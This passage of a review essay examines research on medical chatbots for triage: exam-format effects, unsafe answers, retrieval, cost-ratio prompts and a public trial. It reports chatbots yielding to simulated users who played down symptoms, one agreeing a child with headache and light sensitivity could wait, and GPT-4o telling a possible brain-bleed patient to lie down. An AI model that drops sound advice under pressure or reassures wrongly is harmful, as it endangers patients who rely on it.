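These results contradicted the claim that natural conversation improves triage, and the team withdrew it as a general statement. Free text now did slightly worse overall and much worse in the emergencies.

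However, the 50% is as hard to interpret as the original 51.6%. All the free-text answers that counted as under-triage were graded as recommending care within 24–48 hours, but the team found that they typically told the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones at once, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges had to turn this plan into one letter, and many chose "within 24–48 hours". The safety of the advice depends on what the patient does next, which a test without a user can't measure.

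The reply doesn't show that ChatGPT Health triages safely either, because the team couldn't test the product, which was unavailable in its region. The reply's 16.7% also can't be compared with 51.6%, because the team used only the basic variant of each vignette. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of those four, or 25%, and with so few cases the difference between 16.7% and 25% isn't meaningful.

The asthma case with test results is more informative. The patient has low oxygen, a peak flow well below his usual level and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. Given the original prompt, the six other models sent him to the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. The other models had the same exam rules, so the rules alone cannot explain the failure. ChatGPT Health may have been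 worse at recognizing the danger, or unusually sensitive to the format. A free-text test of the same product could have distinguished between these explanations, but Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) report in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that the version tested is no longer accessible. They found that other models caught 94–100% of these emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%.

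Without test results, the right answer to the asthma case is partly a matter of disagreement between doctors. The six models chose the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs, even with the original prompt. Ramaswamy and colleagues had removed the oxygen and carbon dioxide readings but kept "emergency" as the only correct answer. A physician who audited the reply's results did not think emergency care was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences.

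The objection about format had already come up in peer review, when a reviewer suggested allowing open-ended responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the fixed format let them score answers reproducibly, without subjective interpretation afterward. They also argued that their clear, complete descriptions were easier than real patients' messages, so performance in real use was unlikely to be better. They listed the forced choice as a limitation but tested no other wording. The judges later had trouble with conditional advice, which supports the first argument. The second is plausible because real patients leave things out, but they can also answer questions, and the argument remains untested.

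In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) also examined the internal workings of three small, downloadable models, giving them the same 60 cases. Free text raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points in the smallest model but lowered it by 10 points in a larger model from the same family. In the third model, accuracy was 6.7 points lower with free text, a difference that could be due to chance.

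The researchers also trained a simple classifier to detect emergencies from each model's internal activity. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen emergency above a randomly chosen non-emergency, where 50% is guessing. The classifier scored 95% to 100% while the models were processing the case, but only 53% to 87% just before they chose a letter. So information about urgency was present but became harder to detect. This fits the idea that the format interferes with choosing an answer more than with understanding the case, but doesn't prove it, because the classifier can detect information that the model never uses. The paper and the reply have the same lead author, so the paper isn't independent confirmation.

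For guidance writers, the direction of the effect matters more than its mechanism. An exam format can make one model look worse and another look better, so there is no standard way to convert an exam score into an estimate of how a chatbot performs in conversation.

### Unsafe answers to ordinary questions

The test of 222 patient questions mentioned earlier did not use forced choices. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) typed each question into the chatbots' public websites and saved the answers. Physicians judged whether each answer was acceptable, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

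They found problems in 21.6% of answers from Claude, the best of the four, and 43.2% from Llama, the worst. Claude also had the fewest unsafe answers (5%), while GPT-4o and Llama had the most (13% each). An answer counted as unsafe if something in it could harm a patient who acted on it. This definition covers a wide range of harms, and the percentages don't show how likely or serious they were.

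The questions came from common web searches, such as "How do you fix numbness?" They contained almost no context, and the physicians could mark an answer as problematic for not asking for more. This test is realistic for people who type a few words into a chatbot as they would into a search engine. It probably overstates the problem for someone who mentions their age, their medication and when the numbness started.

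Only one physician rated the four chatbots' answers to each question, so the study can't show how often a second physician would have agreed. Because the same physician rated all four answers, the comparison between chatbots is more reliable than the percentages. A stricter group of physicians might have found twice as many unsafe answers without changing the chatbots' ranking.

Nearly all the answers date from September to December 2024, when the chatbots ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the study is now useful mainly as history and as a method that others can repeat. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* is a newer test that measured under-triage on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. In the high-risk cases the rates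 were 8%, 16% and 22%, from 50 responses each. These figures are a better basis for a current warning than those from 2024, although they cover only one area of medicine.

### When accuracy improves and safety doesn't

Many guides recommend tools that search for sources. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that searching can make a model right more often without making its mistakes safer. The study tested 34 downloadable models on 200 text-only multiple-choice questions about radiology, under six conditions.

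A radiologist had marked wrong options as high-risk if acting on them could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. The researchers also counted "dangerous overconfidence", which required the model to give a high-risk wrong answer consistently when they repeated the question.

| What the model received | Correct | High-risk error | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
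| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Conflicting evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Clean evidence was a short explanation by a clinician who already knew the correct answer. No real user has such a document, so the 94.1% is an upper limit on what good sources could achieve. But it suggests that these models can usually apply the right evidence when they have it, and that finding it is harder.

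To test the effect of conflicting evidence, the researchers added one distracting sentence to the clean version. Accuracy hardly changed, but high-risk errors rose by about a third, which is fewer than two extra errors in 200 questions. Real search results can contain far more than one misleading sentence.

Standard retrieval searched Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, once per question. It made the models slightly more accurate and reduced both kinds of dangerous error. Agentic retrieval searched and reasoned in several steps, then gave the model a structured report. Compared with standard retrieval, it produced about four more correct answers per 200 questions, but also four or five more cases of dangerous overconfidence and one or two more high-risk errors. One possible explanation is that a well-organized report pointing to the wrong answer makes the model more confident in that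 answer.

"Agentic" here describes how the system searched. The system could not prescribe, send or change anything, so the test provides no evidence about the safety of agents that act.

Wind and colleagues also tested two techniques that resemble common advice to users. Asking eight of the models the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer changed accuracy and high-risk errors by less than one percentage point. Taking a vote among three models did no better, on average, than using the best of the three alone. On about 6% of questions, all three models chose the same wrong option. Without sources, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. A user who asked a second chatbot one of those questions would probably get the same dangerous answer and feel reassured.

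The models ranged from very small to very large, and the questions came from exams in one specialty. Leading commercial products may make far fewer mistakes. Accuracy and dangerous overconfidence can rise together, so a guide's author needs test reports that cover both.

### One correct answer and consistently correct answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured whether 18 models stayed correct across closely related questions, whereas most tests use each question once. The Google team wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, in groups of four. One is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer every prompt in a group correctly.

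Most of that drop is what repetition alone would produce. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time:

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.89

Over 20 questions, the figure falls to 54%. So a small error rate can matter a lot to someone who asks a chatbot about a chronic illness every week, even if each answer is probably right.

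The percentages don't carry over to medical advice, because the team chose prompts on which a failure would be surprising and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The results are perhaps most relevant to people who photograph a medicine label or a page of test results and assume the chatbot has read it correctly.

Repeated runs can also reveal differences between models that don't show up in a single run. In the engineering test reported in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the first-run scores of GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6-Sol had overlapping confidence intervals. Over three runs of one set of 25 problems, Astra solved every problem each time, while Sol solved only 16 of them all three times.

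Something similar happened in triage when Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the 16 variants of each of the two emergencies without test results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus recommended it in 7 of the 16 asthma variants and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis variants, although the patient's symptoms never changed. Someone who tried only one variant could have concluded either that Opus recognized the emergency or that it missed it. Consistent advice can still be unsafe, though, and ChatGPT Health gave the same less urgent advice in 15 of the 16 asthma variants.

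### Questions to ask, and instructions a test can support

The following questions are worth asking about any model test:

1. How many different conditions or problems did it cover, as opposed to how many responses?
2. Did the cases come from what people actually ask, or did researchers choose them to expose failures?
3. Could the model ask questions and answer in its own words, and did the result hold when the format changed?
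4. Who decided which answers were correct, and did independent experts agree?
5. Did the researchers count harmful errors separately from harmless ones, and unnecessary alarms as well as missed emergencies?
6. Did they repeat the questions, and how often was the model right every time?
7. Which version did they test, with which sources, and can people still use it?

Few tests will do well on all seven. Falling short matters less when a test supports a specific warning that takes little effort to follow than when it supports a claim about how often chatbots fail, because that claim needs a representative set of cases.

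| Instruction | What model tests contribute |
|---|---|
| "If your inhaler isn't controlling an asthma attack, get emergency help even if a chatbot says it can wait." | ChatGPT Health repeatedly gave less urgent advice. Doctors disagree about the milder version of the case, but the warning costs little. |
| "Don't rely on how sure the chatbot says it is." | ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. |
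| "Don't treat a second chatbot's agreement as proof." | Different models often made the same high-risk errors on radiology questions. |
| "Describe your symptoms without adding that a friend thinks it's nothing." | Such remarks changed some borderline recommendations, mostly within the acceptable range, so this is minor advice. |
| "Give the model the guideline that applies to this patient." | Clean evidence greatly reduced errors, but a clinician had selected it. This is advice for professionals who can recognize the right guideline. |

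Tests of a model without a user give much weaker support for telling people to trust a chatbot. The Oxford trial showed that a model that does well on its own may not help its users do well.

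## What users can change by how they word the request

Users can choose how they word a request, and advice about wording is an intervention whose effect researchers can measure. They need to count over-triage as well as under-triage, because a prompt may help a chatbot catch more emergencies by making it tell nearly everyone to go to the hospital.

### Asking for the estimate and the recommendation separately

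A chatbot that tells a seriously ill patient to wait until tomorrow may have underestimated the chance of an emergency, or it may have estimated the chance correctly but treated it as too small to justify a trip to the hospital. A prompt might fix the second failure, but only the developer can fix the first.

Yamin and colleagues, a team from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, designed their July 2026 study to distinguish the two. They took the vignettes that Ramaswamy and colleagues had written to test ChatGPT Health and gave them to six models. They ran each model at three levels of reasoning, meaning how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The procedure had four steps:

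1. Ask for a probability. The model reads a case and gives a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the patient needs emergency care now. The question doesn't mention costs or what anyone will do with the answer.
2. Ask for a recommendation. In a separate conversation, the model reads the same case and answers yes or no to going to the emergency department immediately.
3. Recover the implied cost ratio. The researchers compare the two sets of answers to find the probability at which the model switches from "no" to "yes". Each switching point corresponds to one cost ratio.
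4. State a cost ratio and ask again. The researchers put a cost ratio in the prompt and check whether the recommendations change accordingly. They tried seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1.

The method needs no access to the inside of the model, so a hospital could use it on a commercial product.

### Deriving the referral threshold

Step 3 relies on a short piece of decision theory. Let *p* be the probability that the patient needs emergency care. If the model advises staying away, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a missed emergency. If it advises going, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of an unnecessary referral. Going is the better advice when

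*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of an unnecessary referral

which rearranges to

*p* > cost of an unnecessary referral ÷ (cost of an unnecessary referral + cost of a miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put a price on a missed heart attack.

| Missed emergency : unnecessary referral | Threshold | Refer when the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1:10 | 10/11 | 91% |
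| 1:1 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 5:1 | 1/6 | 17% |
| 10:1 | 1/11 | 9% |
| 100:1 | 1/101 | 1% |

One vignette describes a 58-year-old former smoker who passed red urine once this morning, without pain, and now feels fine. Suppose two doctors both think he has a 12% chance of needing emergency care. A doctor who applies a ratio of 10:1 will send him to the emergency department, while a doctor who applies 5:1 will book him an appointment. More medical knowledge would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what matters.

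The same formula can be used in reverse to infer how a model weighs the two errors from its decisions. A model that recommends emergency care whenever its own estimate of the chance of an emergency exceeds about 9% is behaving as if a missed emergency were ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Models aren't perfectly consistent, so Yamin and colleagues estimated the ratio that best fitted each model's answers across all the cases. A single threshold generally reproduced 80% to 100% of the decisions. The ratio summarizes a model's behavior, whether or not the model has preferences of its own.

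### What the models did by default

At the high reasoning setting, the models ranked a random emergency above a random non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. But the clear emergencies in these cases came from only two conditions. When a broader analysis added textbook emergencies and counted borderline cases as emergencies, the range fell to 88% to 94%, which is probably a better guide to other conditions.

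When the request didn't state a ratio, the models' implied ratios varied widely, from moderate to strong priority for avoiding missed emergencies. They also changed with the reasoning level, so someone who switches a chatbot from a fast mode to a slower one may get advice based on a different trade-off, and nothing on the screen would show the change.

Defaults also differ for less urgent decisions. A Russian-language news report, *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026), describes an Israeli study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that tested six commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The 225 scenarios paired patients who didn't need a test or treatment with similar patients who did. For example, a young man whose back hurts after moving furniture needs no scan, but a woman who has had breast cancer and has new back pain at night may need one.

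On average, the models recommended unnecessary care in 5.4% of responses and failed to recommend necessary care in 0.6%. Most of the unnecessary recommendations were for thyroid ultrasounds and routine electrocardiograms. In the same contested situations, one model recommended an unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another did so 80% of the time, a disagreement that a patient who asks only one chatbot won't see. The models disagree partly because two American professional bodies give different advice about small thyroid nodules.

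### What happened when the prompt stated a cost ratio

Stating a ratio generally moved the recommendations in the intended direction, but some models followed it much more closely than others.

| Model and setting | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning | Followed it closely across most of the range |
| GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning | Followed it closely |
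| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models with little or no reasoning | Hardly changed, even when the ratio changed greatly |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction, but by less than the prompt asked, especially at extreme ratios |

So the same sentence in a guide could work well with one product and do almost nothing with another. Users may not know which model or reasoning level they are using.

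GPT-5-mini reportedly powered ChatGPT Health during the original test. When the prompt stated a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. In the broader set of cases, the share rose by roughly 30%, with only slightly more unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from the trade-off it applied, because the underlying model could usually tell which patients were in more danger.

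That explanation is plausible but incomplete. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than a simple threshold on GPT-5-mini's estimates would have at the same false-alarm rate. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the product may not have applied one consistent trade-off. They also changed the answer format from the original test by asking a yes-or-no question about emergency care. Removing the option of seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours might change the advice even if nobody mentioned costs.

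The template that Yamin and colleagues published reads more like a textbook exercise than the ordinary language they say they used. It sets the cost of a missed emergency at 10 and the cost of an unnecessary visit at 1, describes the model as trained in decision analysis, and includes an instruction to minimize the expected cost. A version that gave the threshold as a probability worked about as well. An anxious parent is more likely to write "I'd rather go in for nothing than miss something serious". That sentence expresses a similar priority, but the study doesn't show how much it would change the advice.

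### A worked example with 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 people ask two tools about their symptoms, and 100 of them have an emergency. The first tool has a sensitivity of 48% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, close to ChatGPT Health's results on the test vignettes. The second, a more cautious hypothetical tool, has a sensitivity of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. We can compare them by multiplying each tool's missed emergencies by the number of unnecessary referrals considered as bad as one missed emergency, then adding its unnecessary referrals.

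| | First tool | More cautious tool |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 52 | 3 |
| Unnecessary referrals | 90 | 180 |
| Weighted cost at 5:1 | 350 | 195 |
| Weighted cost at 1:1 | 142 | 183 |

The cautious tool catches 49 more emergencies but makes 90 more unnecessary referrals, so the two tools are equally good if a missed emergency is about 1.8 times as bad as an unnecessary referral (90 divided by 49). The cautious tool is clearly better at a ratio of 5:1 and worse at 1:1. Few doctors would consider a missed emergency less than twice as bad as an unnecessary referral, so most would choose the cautious tool here.

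Which tool is better can change when emergencies are rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 people have an emergency, the first tool misses about 5 of them and sends in 99 people unnecessarily. The cautious tool misses almost nobody but sends in 198 people unnecessarily. If a missed emergency is five times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the weighted totals are about 125 for the first tool and 200 for the cautious one. The cautious tool is better only if a missed emergency is more than about 20 times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

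In the main analysis by Yamin and colleagues, 64 of 576 cases (11%) were emergencies. The share will probably be much smaller for a chatbot that people consult about minor symptoms, and may be larger for a hospital's emergency line. Choosing a prompt based on its test results therefore requires estimating how common emergencies are among the people who will use it.

### Why patients shouldn't apply the threshold themselves

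Telling patients to ask the chatbot for the probability of an emergency, and to go to the hospital if it exceeds 17%, would work only if the probabilities were well calibrated. If they were, about 20% of the patients who received an estimate of 20% would have an emergency. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, although they ranked patients well.

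Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk for each patient in a group, and 30% of them need emergency care. A patient who applies the 17% threshold would stay at home, even though the true risk is nearly twice the threshold. The model may still have given these patients higher estimates than less urgent ones, so its estimates can be useful for ranking patients even when they are too low.

Poor calibration also complicates the implied cost ratios. If that model starts recommending emergency care at its own estimate of 10%, it appears to apply a ratio of 9:1. Measured against the true risk of 30%, the ratio is only about 2.3:1, so the model looks more cautious than it is because its estimates are too low.

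A hospital can correct for this by using cases whose urgency its clinicians have reviewed. It first decides how much worse it is to miss an urgent case than to raise a false alarm. It then collects the model's probability for each case, tries different thresholds, and keeps the one with the lowest weighted total of errors. In the example above, the best threshold might be 6% on the model's scale, even though the formula gives 17%. Software can apply that threshold to each new estimate, so the result no longer depends on whether the model follows an instruction about how to weigh the two errors.

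Yamin and colleagues suggest that a modest sample of reviewed cases would be enough to set the threshold. But if 10% of cases are emergencies, a sample of 100 would contain only about 10 of them, and one unusual case could move the threshold considerably. The threshold also depends on how the estimates relate to the real risk, which may change when the developer updates the model or different patients start using the service.

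### Reminding the model about safety

Some prompts tell the model to be careful without mentioning a trade-off. A team led by Mount Sinai tested such reminders on 20 downloadable models in a study published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. According to Market Business News, each case contained an unsafe clinical instruction, and the model had to choose among harmful and safe actions. The reminders encouraged the model to verify the instruction or refer the matter to someone else when a request conflicted with safety.

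Across the experiment, models made harmful choices in 16.6% of responses without a reminder and 10.1% with one. The reminders helped 19 of the 20 models. A brief reminder takes almost no effort, so the result is a good reason to include one, but a 10% rate of harmful choices is far too high to justify relaxing other checks.

The study produced more than 10 million responses, but they came from 601 cases, and 501 of those were variants of 50 templates. The other 100 came from a database of real hospital records, and the results differed between the two groups. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and don't estimate the risk in working hospitals. The fall in harmful choices doesn't show whether the reminders made models question safe orders more often. If they did, busy clinicians might start ignoring the models' objections.

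The researchers repeated questions ten times under the same conditions. In 80.4% of these groups of ten, the model gave the same category of response every time. Some of the other groups included both safe and harmful choices.

Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment. When questions contained a fabricated medical detail, adding a one-line caution cut the chatbots' errors nearly in half. Such a caution can't depend on the user, though, because a patient who has misremembered a drug's name doesn't know the question contains a mistake and has no particular reason to add a warning. The organization that provides the chatbot can add one to every conversation.

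### Telling the model how to reason

Other prompts describe a way of thinking through the case. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) tested two based on research into how people decide under uncertainty. In the recognition-primed prompt, they asked the model whether the case resembled a typical one, what the usual decision would be, and whether that decision would work in practice. In the data-frame prompt, they asked it to form an explanation, look for details that didn't fit, and consider alternatives. The default prompt contained only a request for a classification.

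The 45 cases were symptom descriptions that real people had posted on an "ask the doctor" website, and the researchers corrected only typing errors. Two physicians agreed on whether each person needed emergency care, a non-emergency appointment or only self-care. Kopka and Feufel ran ten ChatGPT models ten times on each case with each prompt, which gave 13,500 responses.

| Correct answers | Default | Recognition-primed | Data-frame |
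|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 cases | 63.3% | 67.6% | 66.7% |
| 13 self-care cases | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |
| 30 non-emergency cases | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |

The overall gain was about four percentage points, nearly all of it from cases where self-care was enough. In 88% of all errors, the models recommended more urgent care than the physicians did. So a prompt can change the balance between over-triage and under-triage without mentioning costs. This may help someone who would otherwise pay for an unnecessary appointment, but it is a reason to check carefully how the prompt affects advice in emergencies.

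The study can't provide that check because it included only two emergencies. The models recognized both every time with the default prompt, but missed them in 1% to 2% of runs with the other prompts. The results were least reassuring for GPT-4.1. The data-frame prompt raised its accuracy in self-care cases from 0% to 39%, but lowered its accuracy in the two emergencies from 100% to 80% (16 of 20 runs). Kopka and Feufel warn against drawing any conclusions about safety from their data.

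The average also includes cases in which the advice got worse. The recognition-primed prompt improved accuracy in 18 of the 45 cases and reduced it in 13, although the reductions were usually smaller. A patient cannot know which group their own case belongs to.

The benefit disappeared in the newest models that Kopka and Feufel tested. Both prompts helped GPT-5.1, but neither helped GPT-5.2, which almost never recommended self-care with any prompt. OpenAI may have made the newer version more likely to recommend professional care, in a way that these prompts couldn't change. Advice to use either prompt based on the GPT-5.1 results would have been out of date one version later.

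### What a patient can do

A patient can tell the chatbot which mistake they fear more, for example by writing, "If there is a realistic chance that this is an emergency, tell me to go now, even if it will probably turn out to be nothing." The results from Yamin and colleagues make it plausible that this would help with some models. Adding this instruction takes little effort, and the main risk is an unnecessary trip. It shouldn't replace a list of warning signs for which people should call an ambulance without asking a chatbot.

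Asking for less caution is more dangerous, because models that follow requests for more caution can also follow requests for less. At a ratio of 1:10, a model that follows instructions perfectly would recommend emergency care only when its estimate exceeded 91%. Few patients would ask for that in numbers, but many might write that they really don't want to go to the hospital or can't afford it. It is unclear whether such remarks have a similar effect, and the original test of ChatGPT Health didn't settle it. It seems safer to ask first how urgent the symptoms are, and to mention cost or inconvenience only after getting an answer.

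Patients can't measure how often their chatbot misses emergencies, find the right threshold for it, or notice when an update changes its default. A guide that gives them a cost function to copy would imply more precision than the evidence supports.

### What an institution should set in advance

A hospital or company that offers a chatbot can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Kopka and Feufel also delivered their prompts this way, so their results are closer to what a provider could achieve than to what a patient would get by typing. The provider can choose the cost ratio, include a safety reminder, fix the reasoning level and test the combination before anyone uses it.

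The right ratio of penalties depends on local conditions. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a triage test for Nigerian primary care, scores models under three sets of penalties. In the set for places with plenty of referral capacity, a missed emergency loses 50 points and an unnecessary referral loses few. In the set for places where the larger hospitals are nearly full, an unnecessary urgent referral loses 8 points, and the penalty for a missed emergency is smaller than in the first set. The same model could score well under one set and badly under the other, so an institution should choose its penalties before it sees the results.

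The choice of ratio also affects people who had no part in making it. A hospital with a full emergency department, or an insurer that pays for each visit, would benefit from a lower ratio than many patients would choose. Yamin and colleagues argue that no ratio is universally correct, and that a system should ask about priorities or apply a clearly stated default that favors safety. An institution could reasonably publish a minimum level of caution and let patients ask for more. Letting them ask for less would bring back the risk that a patient who is frightened or short of money talks the chatbot out of sending them to the hospital.

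Some evidence suggests that instructions written by a provider can help real users. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two versions that guided people through preparing for a doctor's visit. The study was offered to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App. Independent clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to each patient's situation, and about as safe as the others. Participants who had guided conversations were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. But feeling prepared doesn't mean they made better decisions, and they didn't write the chatbot's instructions themselves.

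### Would people write these prompts?

None of the experiments with cost ratios, safety reminders or reasoning prompts tested whether real users would write such instructions. Researchers wrote every prompt and gave it to the model in the same form each time. A person with chest pain may forget the recommended sentence, shorten it, or add it only after the chatbot has given a reassuring answer.

*Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* comes closer to testing users. Its first study varied how much background knowledge the prompts contained, and its second examined the answers that laypeople got about medical screening. The researchers scored the answers against standards for presenting medical evidence. These scores are useful for someone deciding whether to have a screening test, but they don't show whether a person with worrying symptoms would choose the right level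 of care.

If a guide recommends a sentence for users to add to their requests, a randomized trial of it would need to record how many people typed the sentence, how they changed it, what the chatbot then advised, and what people decided. If hardly anyone typed it but the advice improved for those who did, the provider could put the sentence in the system prompt and drop it from the guide.

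## Trials with members of the public

The most detailed evidence on how the public uses a chatbot's medical advice comes from the Oxford trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. People with a chatbot were no better at choosing care than people using their normal sources, and were worse at naming what might be wrong.

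### How the Oxford trial worked

The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the NHS website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group.

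Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. The scenarios included details that didn't matter, such as the subject of the patient's degree, so participants had to decide what to tell the chatbot.

Participants chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions for each scenario. Naming any one of these conditions counted as a correct answer.

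### Where the information was lost

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

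GPT-4o would name a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 typical cases if it had the whole scenario. In 100 conversations with participants, it would mention one in about 66, and at most 34 participants would then name one themselves. So about half of the drop came before the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, and half came afterward.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap somewhat. One match was enough for an answer to count as correct, so longer lists had a better chance of being right. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while a model asked directly may list several.

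The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, that odds ratio implies that about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care. Only 43% of chatbot users' choices were right, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

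In its online summary of *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the team concludes that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The results support this for working out what might be wrong, but not for deciding where to go for care, which usually matters more for safety. People can recognize that they need a hospital without knowing the diagnosis.

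Participants' opinions were a poor measure of how much the chatbot had helped. Those who used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but they were more likely to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

### What the conversations looked like

The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

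With only 30 transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be from about 36% to 70%. But *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of about 11,000 real health conversations with general-purpose chatbots, also found that people may leave out context without realizing it, and that some ask leading questions.

Participants also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants named at the end, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

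The models caused some of the failures. In two conversations, the chatbot first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on an incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling the Australian emergency number. Participants sometimes made things worse by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Two seem to have trusted the chatbot partly because it seemed human or confident.

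One example involved a subarachnoid hemorrhage, or bleeding around the brain. Two participants sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The messages were nearly identical, but only the person who got the right advice said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is one of the main warning signs of this kind of bleeding. This detail may explain why the advice differed, but a single pair can't prove it, because models' answers also vary when the input stays the same. The advice to lie down was dangerous either way, since the other symptoms could also mean meningitis.

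### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

The Oxford team checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. It first gave the models 236 medical licensing questions from the MedQA collection, covering the same conditions as the scenarios. The models mostly passed. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while participants using it scored under 20% on the matching scenario. An exam question supplies the important facts in a doctor's language and includes the right answer among the options, so it skips describing the problem and choosing among the suggestions, the two steps that went wrong in the trial.

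The team then had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their choices were also unrealistically uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

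The simulations gave scores that were too high, and they were also of little use for identifying which scenarios people find difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher on choosing care, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real scores. These estimates are imprecise because they come from ten scenarios per model, so simulation might predict human results a little better than they suggest.

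Newer simulations try to copy people's behavior more closely. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated lay users who reveal only part of their case at first, but its developers use these conversations to train a model rather than test one. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) warn that simulated users are too cooperative unless instructed otherwise. The team simulated users who played down their symptoms and had them talk to three health chatbots that run on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya.

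The chatbots recognized emergencies at first, but then withdrew their advice when the simulated user played down the symptoms without adding any facts. One agreed that a mother could wait until morning to take her child to a clinic, although the child had an ear infection, a bad headache and sensitivity to light. Simulation is useful here because developers can fix such a failure before it harms anyone, but it doesn't show how often real patients argue this way or what they do next. The two lead authors work for UserTrace, the company behind the test method.

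### Old models, invented illnesses and ten cases

Participants in the Oxford trial worked from written symptoms, which made their task easier, but they were not ill, so they had less reason to read a long answer carefully. It's hard to tell which effect matters more. The ten scenarios covered mostly common conditions, and the team thinks results might differ for rare ones.

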